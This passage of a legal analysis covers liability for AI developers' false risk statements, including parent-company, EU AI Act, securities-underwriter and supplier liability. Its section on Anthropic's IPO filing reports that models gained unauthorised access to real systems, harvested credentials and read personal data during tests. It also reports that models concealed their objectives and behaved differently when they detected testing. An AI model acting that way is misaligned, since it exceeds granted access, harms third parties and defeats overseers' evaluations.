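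But a parent can also lower the odds that a court will pierce the veil without making anything safer, by keeping separate bank accounts and proper minutes, which costs far less than $0.5bn. In Thompson's sample, courts pierced the veil in 86% of cases where they found that the owner had mixed its affairs with the company's, and in 67% of cases where they found that the company had neglected formalities such as meetings and records.

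### Does a false risk report help to pierce the veil?

Misrepresentation is one of the best predictors that a court will pierce the corporate veil. In Thompson's sample, courts pierced in 159 of the 169 cases in which they found misrepresentation, but in only 30 of the 391 in which they noted its absence. Oh also found that claims involving fraud or misrepresentation succeeded most often. Gevurtz's *Do Courts Get It Right When Piercing The Corporate Veil?* examined more than 300 decisions that upheld piercing. In about three-quarters of them, the court could rationally have found that the owners had deceived creditors or improperly removed the company's assets.

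However, Thompson's misrepresentation category covers false statements about a company's finances or about who would pay its bills. The typical victim is a supplier that gave credit because it thought the subsidiary had money or the parent would pay. A false risk report deceives people about danger, and someone hurt in an accident may never have read it. Only 13 of Thompson's 226 tort cases involved misrepresentation, although courts pierced the corporate veil in 12 of them.

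The Florida test also requires misuse of the corporate form. A lie about a model's risk does not by itself show such misuse, because a company could tell the same lie about a model it trained in its own research department. A claimant would have a stronger case with evidence that the parent created a thinly funded subsidiary to release dangerous models without paying for the consequences. Evidence that the parent promised a regulator it would cover the subsidiary's liabilities, but never intended to, would bring the case even closer to Thompson's cases.

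Claimants could argue that an AI subsidiary had too little capital for the risks it took, but courts would need to decide how much is enough. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Their complaint, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, cites a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. If a developer needs enough capital to cover such an incident, practically every developer has too little, and a court might hesitate to adopt that standard.

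### When the parent is liable for its own acts

*United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) arose under Superfund, the cleanup law that also exposed lenders to liability. In 1965, CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, created a subsidiary to buy a chemical business near Muskegon, Michigan. The plant kept polluting. CPC sold the subsidiary in 1972, the next owner went bankrupt in 1977, and state officials found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums of waste. The federal government planned a cleanup costing tens of millions of dollars and sued CPC, among others.

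The trial court held CPC liable, largely because it had chosen the subsidiary's board and filled senior posts with its own officials. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. Under its opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, a parent is liable for what its subsidiary did (derivative liability) only if the corporate veil is pierced, but is liable for what it did itself, in this case operating the plant, without any veil piercing (direct liability).

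A court deciding whether a parent is directly liable must therefore look at the parent's dealings with the plant, regardless of how firmly the parent controls the subsidiary. Operating a plant here means managing work specifically related to leaks or waste disposal, or making decisions about compliance with environmental rules.

The court treated it as normal for an owner to monitor its subsidiary's performance, supervise its finances and capital budget, and set general policies. A parent may also put its own directors on the subsidiary's board. Courts presume that people who hold posts at both companies act for the subsidiary while doing its business. The presumption weakens if they do something plainly bad for the subsidiary but good for the parent.

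CPC risked liability because of the conduct of G.R.D. Williams, its director of governmental and environmental affairs, who had no post at the subsidiary. The trial court found that Williams exerted control over the subsidiary's environmental matters and issued directives about its replies to regulators. The Supreme Court thought this might be "eccentric under accepted norms of parental oversight" and sent the case back. Cannon and Michaels (2003), in *US v Bestfoods Postscript*, report that Williams had asked the subsidiary for news of pollution problems and copies of its correspondence. The trial court later decided that CPC had not operated the plant.

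The same distinction would apply fairly naturally to risk reports. A parent's board that receives a safety briefing every quarter is monitoring the subsidiary's performance. If one of the parent's lawyers, who holds no post at the subsidiary, rewrites the subsidiary's risk report to remove a failed test, the parent is helping to make the false statement.

Ordinary tort law can also make a parent liable for taking part in a wrong, even though no AI law imposes Superfund's strict liability on whoever "operates" a model. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), a case about a fatal refinery fire, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a parent could be liable if it imposed a budget strategy through its own specific directions, in disregard of the subsidiary's interests, and injury was foreseeable. A parent that ordered its AI subsidiary to cut safety testing to meet a release date might face a similar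 claim.

A parent company might also be covered directly by SB 53, California's reporting law. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, which might include a parent that orders a particular training run. The law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would then apply to the parent itself.

### What subsidiaries did after Bestfoods

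Before Bestfoods in 1998, the federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company was liable for its subsidiary's pollution. Three courts held the parent liable if it had the power to control the subsidiary's activities, and four only if it actually exercised control. The remaining four required veil piercing. Bestfoods reduced parents' exposure in the territory of the first seven courts and made much less difference elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2021) used this difference in *The Limits of Limited Liability* to test whether parent liability had been reducing subsidiaries' pollution.

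The working paper Akey and Appel (2020) covers plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies between 1994 and 2003. Its main estimates compare plants that have the same parent but are in different parts of the country, and allow for national trends in the use of each chemical.

| Outcome | Change at affected plants relative to others |
|---|---|
| Toxic releases to the ground | Up 5–9% |
| Toxic releases to the ground, publicly traded parents only | Up about 17% |
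| Likelihood of improving a production process to cut pollution | Down 15–35%, depending on the estimate |
| Likelihood of improving operating practices, such as record keeping | No clear change |
| Production and employment | No clear change |
| Likelihood of a "high risk" credit score | Up 23% |

Subsidiaries seem to have polluted more because they spent less on equipment and cleaner processes, rather than because they produced more. The increase came from subsidiaries with weaker credit scores, where a parent was most likely to have to pay. Pollution did not increase at plants without a parent company, so a regional boom or a change in local attitudes is an unlikely explanation. Investors apparently expected parents to benefit, since the share prices of the more exposed parents rose by around 1% relative to others after the Supreme Court heard arguments in the case.

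This evidence covers a wider area than Bellon's study of lenders. Akey and Appel left out each court's territory in turn and still found an increase. But the percentages are rough, because nearly 85% of the records showed no ground releases, and percentage changes are hard to interpret when so many values are zero.

As in Bellon's study, the plants reported their own releases. The reporting law penalises false figures but not high emissions. In 2015, a wholly owned subsidiary of Monsanto was fined $600,000 under the chemical reporting laws. An official audit found that plants' figures were within 3% of the surveyors' estimates in most industries. Small fines may be enough to keep reports fairly accurate when an inspector can check the quantity, but a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk is much harder to check.

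The study supports the view that a liable parent makes its subsidiary more careful. It does not show how parents did this, or whether they gave up any supervision to avoid liability before 1998. After Bestfoods, parents could still choose directors and approve spending, so they kept most of their influence over pollution but had less reason to reduce it.

The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* describes a later study, which found that adding one layer to a corporate hierarchy was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. Part of that association may exist because companies put their dirtiest work in subsidiaries to begin with. It hardly matters to victims whether the subsidiary made the work more dangerous or the parent created the subsidiary because the work was already dangerous.

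### England: liability for supervising

English courts ask whether the parent owed the victims a duty of care of its own. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a British mining group over pollution from a copper mine that its subsidiary ran. The UK Supreme Court held that a parent's duty depends on how far it used its opportunity to "take over, intervene in, control, supervise or advise" the management of the relevant activity. The court found that the villagers had an arguable case, so their claim could go ahead in England.

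The court relied partly on what Vedanta had published about its oversight of its subsidiaries' environmental standards. It added that a parent that publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries may owe a duty even if it doesn't supervise them, because it has failed to carry out a responsibility it took on. A parent's public claims about group-wide AI safety reviews could therefore become a reason to hold it liable.

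*Okpabi v Shell* (2021) went further on group policies. Nigerian communities had sued Shell's parent company over oil spills from pipelines that a subsidiary operated. The Court of Appeal thought that issuing group-wide policies could not create a duty of care. The Supreme Court disagreed and again let the case proceed, reasoning that a parent's policies might contain errors that cause harm when a subsidiary follows them, or that the parent might take active steps to enforce them. Under *Bestfoods*, by contrast, setting general policies is a normal part of ownership.

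Neither ruling held a parent liable, but an English court had already done so in *Chandler v Cape* (2012), where the parent knew more than its subsidiary about the dangers of asbestos and should have protected the subsidiary's workers.

The English approach gives victims a good claim against a parent that knew about a danger and had the power to deal with it. It also gives a cautious parent a reason to stay out of its subsidiary's safety decisions and say little about them. A parent that supervises well may still be better off, because a duty of care leads to liability only if the parent was careless, but its lawyers might prefer that it have no duty at all.

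### The EU: liability for owning

Under EU competition law, a parent gains much less by staying out of its subsidiary's affairs. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that if a parent owns all of a subsidiary's shares, the European Commission may presume that the parent has decisive influence over it. The two companies then count as one undertaking, and the Commission can fine them jointly for a cartel that only the subsidiary joined. The presumption also applies to parents that own nearly all the shares.

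A parent can rebut the presumption by proving that its subsidiary decides its own conduct in the market, but parents rarely succeed. In *Goldman Sachs v Commission* (2021), the court applied similar reasoning to a financial investor. A Goldman Sachs fund held all the voting rights in the cable maker Prysmian, though not always all the shares. Goldman Sachs argued that it was merely an investor, but the court held it jointly liable for a fine of about €37m.

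| Rule | What makes the parent liable | Effect of closer supervision on that liability |
|---|---|---|
| US veil piercing | Domination and misuse of the corporate form | Little, unless it becomes domination |
| Bestfoods | Operating the hazardous facility | None for normal oversight, but a large increase for hands-on decisions |
| English duty of care | Managing, supervising or advising on the activity, or claiming to | An increase |
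| EU presumption | Owning all or nearly all the shares | Almost none |

If a parent will be liable whatever it does, it may as well try to prevent the wrong. The problem Arlen identified remains, because an internal audit can still produce evidence for the authorities. The Commission's leniency policy partly deals with this by sparing the first company that reports a cartel. The presumption also loses force when ownership is spread out. If a parent holds 60% of the shares, the Commission has to prove that it actually influenced the subsidiary, which again gives the parent a reason to keep its distance.

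### Google, SpaceX and OpenAI

Google's AI work is the simplest case because Google DeepMind is part of Google, which earns nearly all of Alphabet's revenue. A claimant who wins against Google therefore rarely needs to recover money from its parent, Alphabet. The advocacy groups' complaint names Google LLC but not Alphabet, and the mother in the Character.AI case told the court she wished to drop Alphabet as a defendant. The corporate veil would matter much more if Alphabet moved its frontier training into a new company with few assets.

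SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in 2026. The complaint names SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. and SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC as defendants, but not Space Exploration Technologies Corp., which builds the rockets. A claimant would struggle to pierce the corporate veil if the AI companies keep their own accounts and make their own decisions, but would have a stronger claim if they share staff and business activities with the rocket company. Thompson found that courts pierced the veil in 69% of cases where they cited shared employees and 81% where they cited shared business activities.

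Elon Musk's role would not by itself make SpaceX liable for what its AI subsidiary did. Under Bestfoods, a court would presume that an executive with posts at both companies was acting for the subsidiary when deciding to release one of its models. To rebut that presumption, a claimant would have to show something unusual, such as a release that endangered the subsidiary but helped the parent raise money. Orders from a SpaceX manager who had no post at the subsidiary would be better evidence.

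When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, would hold about 26% of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and appoint its directors. The Foundation also kept a safety committee that can halt a model's release.

Parents normally appoint directors, but deciding whether a particular model is safe enough to release resembles operating the plant. In England, the committee's work would be strong evidence that the Foundation supervised the dangerous activity. The EU presumption would probably not apply to a 26% holding, so an authority would have to prove decisive influence from the Foundation's actual conduct and its power over the board. Of these tests, only the EU's would give the Foundation little reason to weaken its committee, since its power over the board would count against it whatever the committee did.

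Holding the Foundation liable might not bring victims much money. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130bn in October 2025, but a catastrophe that bankrupted the operating company would make that stake almost worthless. A parent whose wealth is mostly shares in its subsidiary becomes judgment-proof when the subsidiary does. The advocacy groups avoid this problem because they seek a court order restraining the developers rather than damages.

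### Are EU AI Act fines based on the whole group's turnover?

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models, including frontier models, up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Providers risk this fine if they intentionally or negligently give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a Commission request. Under Article 99, a company that misleads national authorities or the bodies that certify AI systems risks a fine of up to 1% of turnover or €7.5m. Lower limits apply to small firms.

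Neither Article 99 nor Article 101 of the AI Act states whether turnover means that of the company at fault or of its whole group. Article 99 refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", a term that covers parent and subsidiary together in competition law. The EU's data-protection law uses the same word for its fines, and in a 2025 case about the furniture retailer ILVA, the Court of Justice held that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking. But that law, unlike the AI Act, expressly refers to the competition-law meaning. Article 99 therefore probably means group turnover. Article 101 is less clear because it refers only to the turnover of "providers".

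The maximum fine could be much higher if it is based on the group's turnover rather than the subsidiary's. Suppose an AI subsidiary has a turnover of €1bn and its group has a turnover of €300bn. A fine of three per cent would be €30m based on the subsidiary's turnover and €9bn based on the group's. The smaller fine is far less than the $200m that a false report was worth in the earlier example.

A parent may also be the provider itself. The AI Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed for it and puts it on the market under its own name, so a parent that sells its subsidiary's model under the parent's brand could owe the fine directly. If only the subsidiary is the provider, it might be unable to pay a €9bn fine. In a competition case, the Commission could collect the unpaid amount from the parent. The AI Act has no explicit rule allowing this, so a fine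 might be based on the group's size but owed only by the subsidiary.

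## Can investors and underwriters be held liable for a developer's false statements about risk?

US securities law can make underwriters, directors and controlling shareholders pay for a developer's false statements about risk, but only to people who bought its securities, not to people injured by its models. To avoid liability, underwriters, the banks that sell a company's shares to the public, must prove that they investigated. Ordinary investors aren't liable, and controlling shareholders can sometimes avoid liability by showing that they didn't know the statements were false.

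### The duty to investigate

A company that sells shares to the US public must normally file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if, when the registration statement took effect, it contained a material falsehood or was misleading because it left out a material fact. A fact is material if it would be important to a reasonable investor. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive them.

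The company has almost no defence. Its directors, the executives who signed the document and the underwriters each have a due-diligence defence if they can prove that they investigated reasonably and believed, on reasonable grounds, that the statements were true. If a passage rests on an outside expert's authority, as audited accounts do, they only have to prove that they did not doubt it and had no reasonable ground to doubt it.

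*Escott v. BarChris* (1968) shows how demanding the defence can be. A builder of bowling alleys had overstated its business in a prospectus. The underwriters had asked its managers sensible questions but did little to check the answers against company records, and a New York federal court rejected their defence. In litigation over the telephone company WorldCom, a New York court held in 2004 that underwriters might not be able to rely even on audited accounts if there were warning signs. The banks that had sold WorldCom's bonds settled for about $6bn.

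Like Arlen and Kraakman's proposal, Section 11 rewards backers that monitor. It is more generous, because an underwriter that investigates properly owes nothing even if the prospectus is false.

### Control persons

Section 15 of the same act extends liability to a control person, meaning anyone who controls a company or individual liable under section 11. Section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 does the same for violations of that act, such as breaches of Rule 10b-5, which prohibits fraud in connection with buying or selling securities. Rule 10b-5 also covers statements outside prospectuses, so a listed developer's safety report could breach it if the report misled investors. The investors would have to prove that the developer knew the report was false or was reckless about its accuracy.

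| | Section 11 | Section 15 | Section 20(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be liable besides the developer | Underwriters, directors, signatories, named experts | Control persons | Control persons |
| What the investor must prove | A material falsehood or omission in the registration statement | A section 11 violation (or a similar one) and control | A violation of the 1934 act and control |
| Defence | Reasonable investigation and reasonable belief | No knowledge of the facts and no reasonable ground to believe they existed | Good faith, and did not induce the violation |
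| Who must prove the defence | Defendant | Defendant | Defendant |

Federal regulators define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, a contract or other means. Courts apply the definition differently. In California, investors generally must show that the defendant actually exercised power over the company. Federal courts in New York also require proof under section 20(a) that the control person took some culpable part in the fraud.

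An underwriter loses its defence if it asks no questions, but a controlling shareholder may keep its defence under section 15 as long as nothing gave it reason to suspect a problem. Arlen's monitoring problem therefore remains for controlling investors.

### Investors' losses and everyone else's

Securities law compensates investors for paying too much. In the running example, suppose investors buy the whole developer relying on a prospectus that gives the chance of an accident as 1%, when it is really 2%. They value the $30bn project at $29.7bn, but it is worth only $29.4bn. If the truth comes out before any accident, they have lost $0.3bn. The extra risk costs other people $0.9bn on average, but they cannot claim under these rules.

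If an accident bankrupts the developer, its investors can sue the underwriters, who may reduce the damages by proving that something other than the false statement caused part of the loss. People harmed by the accident have no such claim. In *Blue Chip Stamps* (1975), the Supreme Court limited private suits under Rule 10b-5 to buyers and sellers of securities.

Section 11 doesn't protect every investor either. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that buyers must trace their shares to the registration statement they say is false. Tracing becomes difficult once shares that insiders acquired privately start trading alongside those from the public offering.

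### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that its registration statement took effect on November 18, and that the company and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5bn. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led a group of 22 underwriters. Section 11 normally caps an underwriter's liability at the total price of the shares it underwrote, so a bank that underwrote a fifth of the offering could owe up to $18.7bn.

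The risk section makes up about 30% of Anthropic's IPO filing, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that this might reduce its ability to measure how well aligned they are.

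According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

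Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot", mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary business problems. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic considered how AI could harm its shareholders but not how its products could harm everyone else, although securities law largely requires companies to disclose only the risks to shareholders.

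An investor would struggle to win a case claiming that Anthropic gave a disclosed risk too little emphasis, because someone who has read that the technology might threaten humanity can hardly claim that the company hid the possibility. But a general warning does not excuse hiding a specific event. Alphabet had warned investors that security failures could hurt its business, but investors sued because it had not disclosed a privacy flaw it had already found in its Google+ social network. A federal appeals court let the case proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350m.

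A risk estimate is usually an opinion, which is harder to prove false than a statement of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company omits important facts about the opinion's basis. A developer might break this rule by writing that it believes its safeguards are adequate without mentioning that it never tested them against a determined attacker.

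### What the banks would have to check

Anthropic's underwriters could not rely on the government to check these claims. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on the prospectus's "accuracy or adequacy". To use the due-diligence defence, the underwriters would probably need to examine the records behind the main safety claims.

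For the four unauthorised intrusions, the banks would need to read the incident reports and at least some of the models' logs, and ask whether there were any others. In their letter, the founders claim that Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had built satisfactory safeguards, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*. The banks could compare that claim with board minutes, test results and the dates on which customers got access. Anthropic also disclosed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, so the banks would want to see what the agency had asked for and how the company had replied.

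Bankers and their lawyers are used to checking contracts and accounts, but few could tell from a model's logs whether it had tried to evade oversight. They could hire technical evaluators. If Anthropic named an evaluator as an expert in the registration statement, with the evaluator's consent, the banks could rely on the part it certified unless they had reason to doubt it. The evaluator would then be liable to investors for that part, subject to its own due-diligence defence. That would give it a strong reason to be careful, but it might refuse the job.

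Even a careful evaluator could miss a danger. Gadinis notes Anthropic's warnings that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test and that its monitoring does not cover all deployments. But the law requires a reasonable investigation, so a bank could keep its defence even if it missed a hidden danger.

The duty is also brief, because it concerns the registration statement as it stood on November 18, and section 11 does not require the banks to examine the next model. Gadinis considers monitoring the weakest part of Anthropic's system and points out that, in corporate scandals from Equity Funding to FTX, insiders knew long before outsiders did. An underwriter can examine a company closely, but usually only when the company is raising money.

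### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic splits control between its founders and a trust. Its seven co-founders own a company, the Founder LLC, whose single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic described this arrangement in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the registration took effect.

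The founders look like the clearest control persons. Anthropic calls itself a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's listing rules, which doesn't decide the question under section 15 but would make control awkward to deny. Two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, also run the company as chief executive and president. But the Class F share follows the public's votes if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A founder with no management role could argue that a seventh of the Founder LLC is not control.

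The trust can choose most of the board, which gives it considerable power over management. However, the trustees could argue that they had no part in running the company or writing the prospectus, which might be enough to avoid liability in a California court. The trust's power over the board is also limited, because the nominating committee can refuse its choice for one designated seat and put the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one by TechCrunch.

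Neither the Founder LLC's share nor the trust's carries any right to Anthropic's profits, so winning a claim against either might bring investors very little. Each founder, however, owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth almost $20bn at the offering price, according to Lichtenberg. But a catastrophe could wipe out most of that value, as it could with the OpenAI Foundation's stake.

Outside investors have much less control. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that preferred shareholders chose only one of Anthropic's seven directors before the offering. That director, Yasmin Razavi, is a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital. Any director in office when the registration took effect is personally liable under section 11 unless they can establish a due-diligence defence. Spark would be liable only if it controlled Anthropic or another liable party, and one board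 seat would probably not be enough to establish control.

Some of Anthropic's wealthiest backers have no ordinary votes. Alongside the public offering, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and a TSMC subsidiary bought $26bn of non-voting Class N shares, a class Amazon also holds. But control can also come from a contract, and Anthropic depends on some of these companies for chips and cloud computing. Courts have generally been reluctant to treat a supplier's ordinary bargaining power as control, but a cloud company that dictated what Anthropic could publish about its models would find it harder to deny having control.

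Investors may not currently need anyone besides Anthropic to pay them. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131bn on hand before the offering, and the share sales raised about $118bn more, before expenses. On those figures, it could also pay for the $90bn accident in the running example. But Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800bn on computing, so the money may not last long, and unpaid suppliers would compete with victims in a bankruptcy.

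### Does underwriter liability improve disclosure?

The evidence suggests that the threat of liability leads companies to disclose more, though they and their underwriters can instead protect themselves by lowering the offering price. *Litigation Risk, Strategic Disclosure and the Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings* (Hanley and Hoberg, 2012) studied how companies revised their prospectuses before going public. Strong disclosure protected them against every type of shareholder suit, while a lower price protected them only against section 11 suits, because damages there depend on how far the shares fall below the offering price. Underwriters that failed to protect themselves adequately lost market share.

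An underwriter worried about a hidden risk can push for a lower offering price instead of investigating further, a little like Pitchford's lenders, who respond to liability by changing the price of the loan. The lower price partly protects new shareholders but does nothing for people whom the model might injure.

*The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information and the Performance of New Issues* (Simon, 1989) found that returns on new shares became less dispersed after the 1933 act introduced these rules, which suggests that investors could value the shares more accurately. Average returns improved for new companies on the smaller exchanges, where buyers had overpaid, but not on the New York Stock Exchange. However, the act introduced compulsory disclosure and liability together, during the Depression, so the study cannot isolate the effect of making underwriters liable.

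Both studies concern information that matters to share prices, and neither tests whether bankers can uncover a technical danger. Liability also leaves companies plenty of freedom in how they describe risk. Gadinis contrasts Anthropic's filing with SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus, which was subject to the same liability rules and presented the "Unhinged" voice mode of its Grok chatbot as a way to give users "greater flexibility and control".

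The length of a risk section also doesn't show how honest it is. A company can easily list every imaginable danger, and doing so makes it harder for investors to claim that they were not warned. A precise account of one failed test is more useful to readers but riskier for the company. Chakravorti notes Anthropic's own warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

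### Backers that help with a false statement

The Supreme Court has made it hard to sue a backer that helps a developer mislead investors but does not control the developer. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), a bank that was supposed to protect bondholders had postponed an independent check on the value of the land securing their bonds, despite signs that the existing appraisal was out of date. The issuer then defaulted. The court held that private investors cannot use section 10(b), the provision behind Rule 10b-5, to sue anyone for aiding and abetting a fraud.

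In *Stoneridge* (2008), the cable company Charter overpaid two makers of set-top boxes, which returned the money by buying advertising from Charter. This made Charter's revenue look larger. Investors sued the suppliers, alleging that they had helped to disguise the arrangement with false paperwork. The court rejected the suit because the investors had never relied on anything the suppliers told them. AI companies also make two-way deals, in which a chip maker buys shares in a developer that buys its chips. These deals can be legitimate, but if a developer misreported one, *Stoneridge* would often protect the chip maker from suits by the developer's shareholders, even if the chip maker knew about the misreporting.

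A backer that writes a false statement may not be liable for it either. *Janus* (2011) involved an investment adviser that had helped prepare prospectuses for funds that were legally separate from it. The court decided that only someone with "ultimate authority over the statement" makes it under Rule 10b-5. A cloud company that drafted a misleading safety section for a developer's prospectus could therefore argue that the developer alone made the statement.

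It could not safely send that section to investors. In *Lorenzo* (2019), an investment banker emailed prospective buyers false claims that his boss had supplied about a company's assets. The banker was not the maker of the statements under *Janus*, but the court held that knowingly circulating them with intent to defraud also broke the rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought that case, and private investors using the same theory would also have to show that they relied on the deception.

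The Commission has more power than private investors to pursue those who help with securities fraud. In 1995, Congress allowed it to pursue people who help knowingly, and in 2010 Congress extended that power to cover people who help recklessly. The Commission may therefore be able to act against a backer that helps a developer misreport risk, even when shareholders cannot sue that backer.

### False claims to the government

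Investors can be liable under the False Claims Act even if no securities were sold. The Act makes anyone who knowingly causes a false claim for federal money liable for three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Knowledge includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so an investor who avoids learning the truth may still be liable. Employees and other insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

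The best-known case against a private equity owner involved South Bay Mental Health Center, a group of clinics in Massachusetts. A former employee, Christine Martino-Fleming, alleged that the clinics billed Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, for treatment by unqualified or improperly supervised staff. The investment firm H.I.G. controlled South Bay through a holding company, and its representatives held most board seats.

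In May 2021, a federal trial court refused to dismiss the case against H.I.G. before trial. There was evidence that its board members had learned of the staffing problems, had the power to fix them, and rejected recommendations to do so. A jury could therefore find that H.I.G. had knowingly caused the false claims. H.I.G. settled that October for $19.95m and two former executives settled for another $5.05m, so no jury decided whether H.I.G. was liable.

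Another 2021 settlement gives investors less encouragement to monitor. Ancor, an investor in a company that provided brain-activity tests, paid about $1.8m. The Justice Department alleged that Ancor had discovered illegal payments to doctors while examining the company before investing, and then allowed them to continue. Ancor might have been harder to sue if it had investigated less thoroughly, although stopping the payments would have been safer still.

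The cases closest to AI safety involve cybersecurity. In 2025, the Justice Department settled with Aero Turbine, a defence contractor, and its private equity owner, Gallant Capital, over failures to protect sensitive military data. Together they paid $1.75m, and the department gave them credit for reporting the problem themselves. The gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8m the same year over claims that it sold federal agencies machines with security flaws. The department's theory did not depend on anyone having exploited the flaws, so a developer that lied to an agency about a model's safeguards could face liability even if no accident had occurred.

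However, the act covers only claims for government money. Nolan notes that President Trump said in February 2026 that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. If agencies buy nothing from a developer, even a serious lie about its models may not lead to a false claim.

### Musk's claim against Microsoft

Although *Central Bank* rules out aiding-and-abetting claims in private securities suits, state law sometimes allows such claims, including in some personal-injury cases. Elon Musk brought such a claim against Microsoft, alleging that it knowingly helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties to the non-profit he had helped found. Musk's side put Microsoft's wrongful gains at between $13.3bn and $25.1bn. In January 2026, the judge allowed the claim to go to trial.

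A jury rejected Musk's $150bn suit that May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Microsoft could be liable for aiding a breach of duty only if there had been a breach, so the verdict left Musk with no basis for recovering money from it. Even if Musk had won, Microsoft would not have been answerable for what OpenAI said about the danger of its models, because the case was about OpenAI's obligations as a charity.

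## When is a cloud or chip supplier liable for the developer it serves?

A company that sells chips or cloud computing to an AI developer is rarely liable for the harm the developer does with them. The main exceptions are suppliers that know about a wrong and give substantial help with it, and suppliers that help build a defective component into the developer's product. In May 2025, a Florida court let both kinds of claim go ahead against Google, which had supplied Character.AI with cloud computing, but the case settled before trial.

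### Aiding and abetting

Someone who aids and abets a wrong can owe the victim damages alongside the wrongdoer. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out the usual test in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit by the mother of a 14-year-old Character.AI user. The claimant must show that somebody else committed a wrong, that the defendant actually knew about it, and that the defendant gave substantial assistance. A supplier is therefore not liable for aiding and abetting if it only should have noticed the wrong or recklessly ignored signs of it.

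Courts often rely on *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983) to decide whether help was substantial. In that case, a burglar killed a man during a break-in. The burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, had for years kept the books for his sales of stolen goods. She was not at the break-in and did not know he would kill anyone, but a federal appeals court held her liable for the death because she knew he was doing something illegal and violence was a foreseeable result. The court weighed the kind of wrong, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relationship with the wrongdoer and state of mind, and how long the help lasted.

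If a cloud company hosts a developer for years, the amount and duration of its help would weigh toward liability. But the company is not present when the developer decides what to release, and it may know nothing about the danger.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court made it much harder to sue a supplier of ordinary services. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a US anti-terrorism law after an attack claimed by ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and did too little to stop it. The court unanimously rejected the claim because ISIS had used the platforms "just like everyone else" and the companies had not given the attack any special help. The justices worried that a looser rule would make ordinary merchants liable whenever a customer misused what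 they sold.

The court left open the possibility that a supplier could be liable if it does something unusual. It cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug wholesaler had mailed a small-town doctor far more morphine than an honest practice could use. A large order is weaker evidence of wrongdoing in AI, because honest developers also need enormous numbers of chips.

*Cox v. Sony* (2026) went further, although it concerned copyright. Record companies had repeatedly told the internet provider Cox that customers were sharing music illegally, and Cox kept many of those customers connected. A jury ordered it to pay $1bn in 2019. An appeals court threw out that sum but agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement by serving people it knew would infringe again. The Supreme Court reversed that finding in March 2026. It held that a provider is liable only if it intended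 customers to infringe, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. A claimant can show intent by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed liability too much.

State courts do not have to apply *Cox*, a copyright ruling, to injury claims. If they did, a cloud company could know that a developer was misleading the public about its models and still host them without becoming liable, since computing power has many honest uses.

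### Why the Florida court treated Google differently

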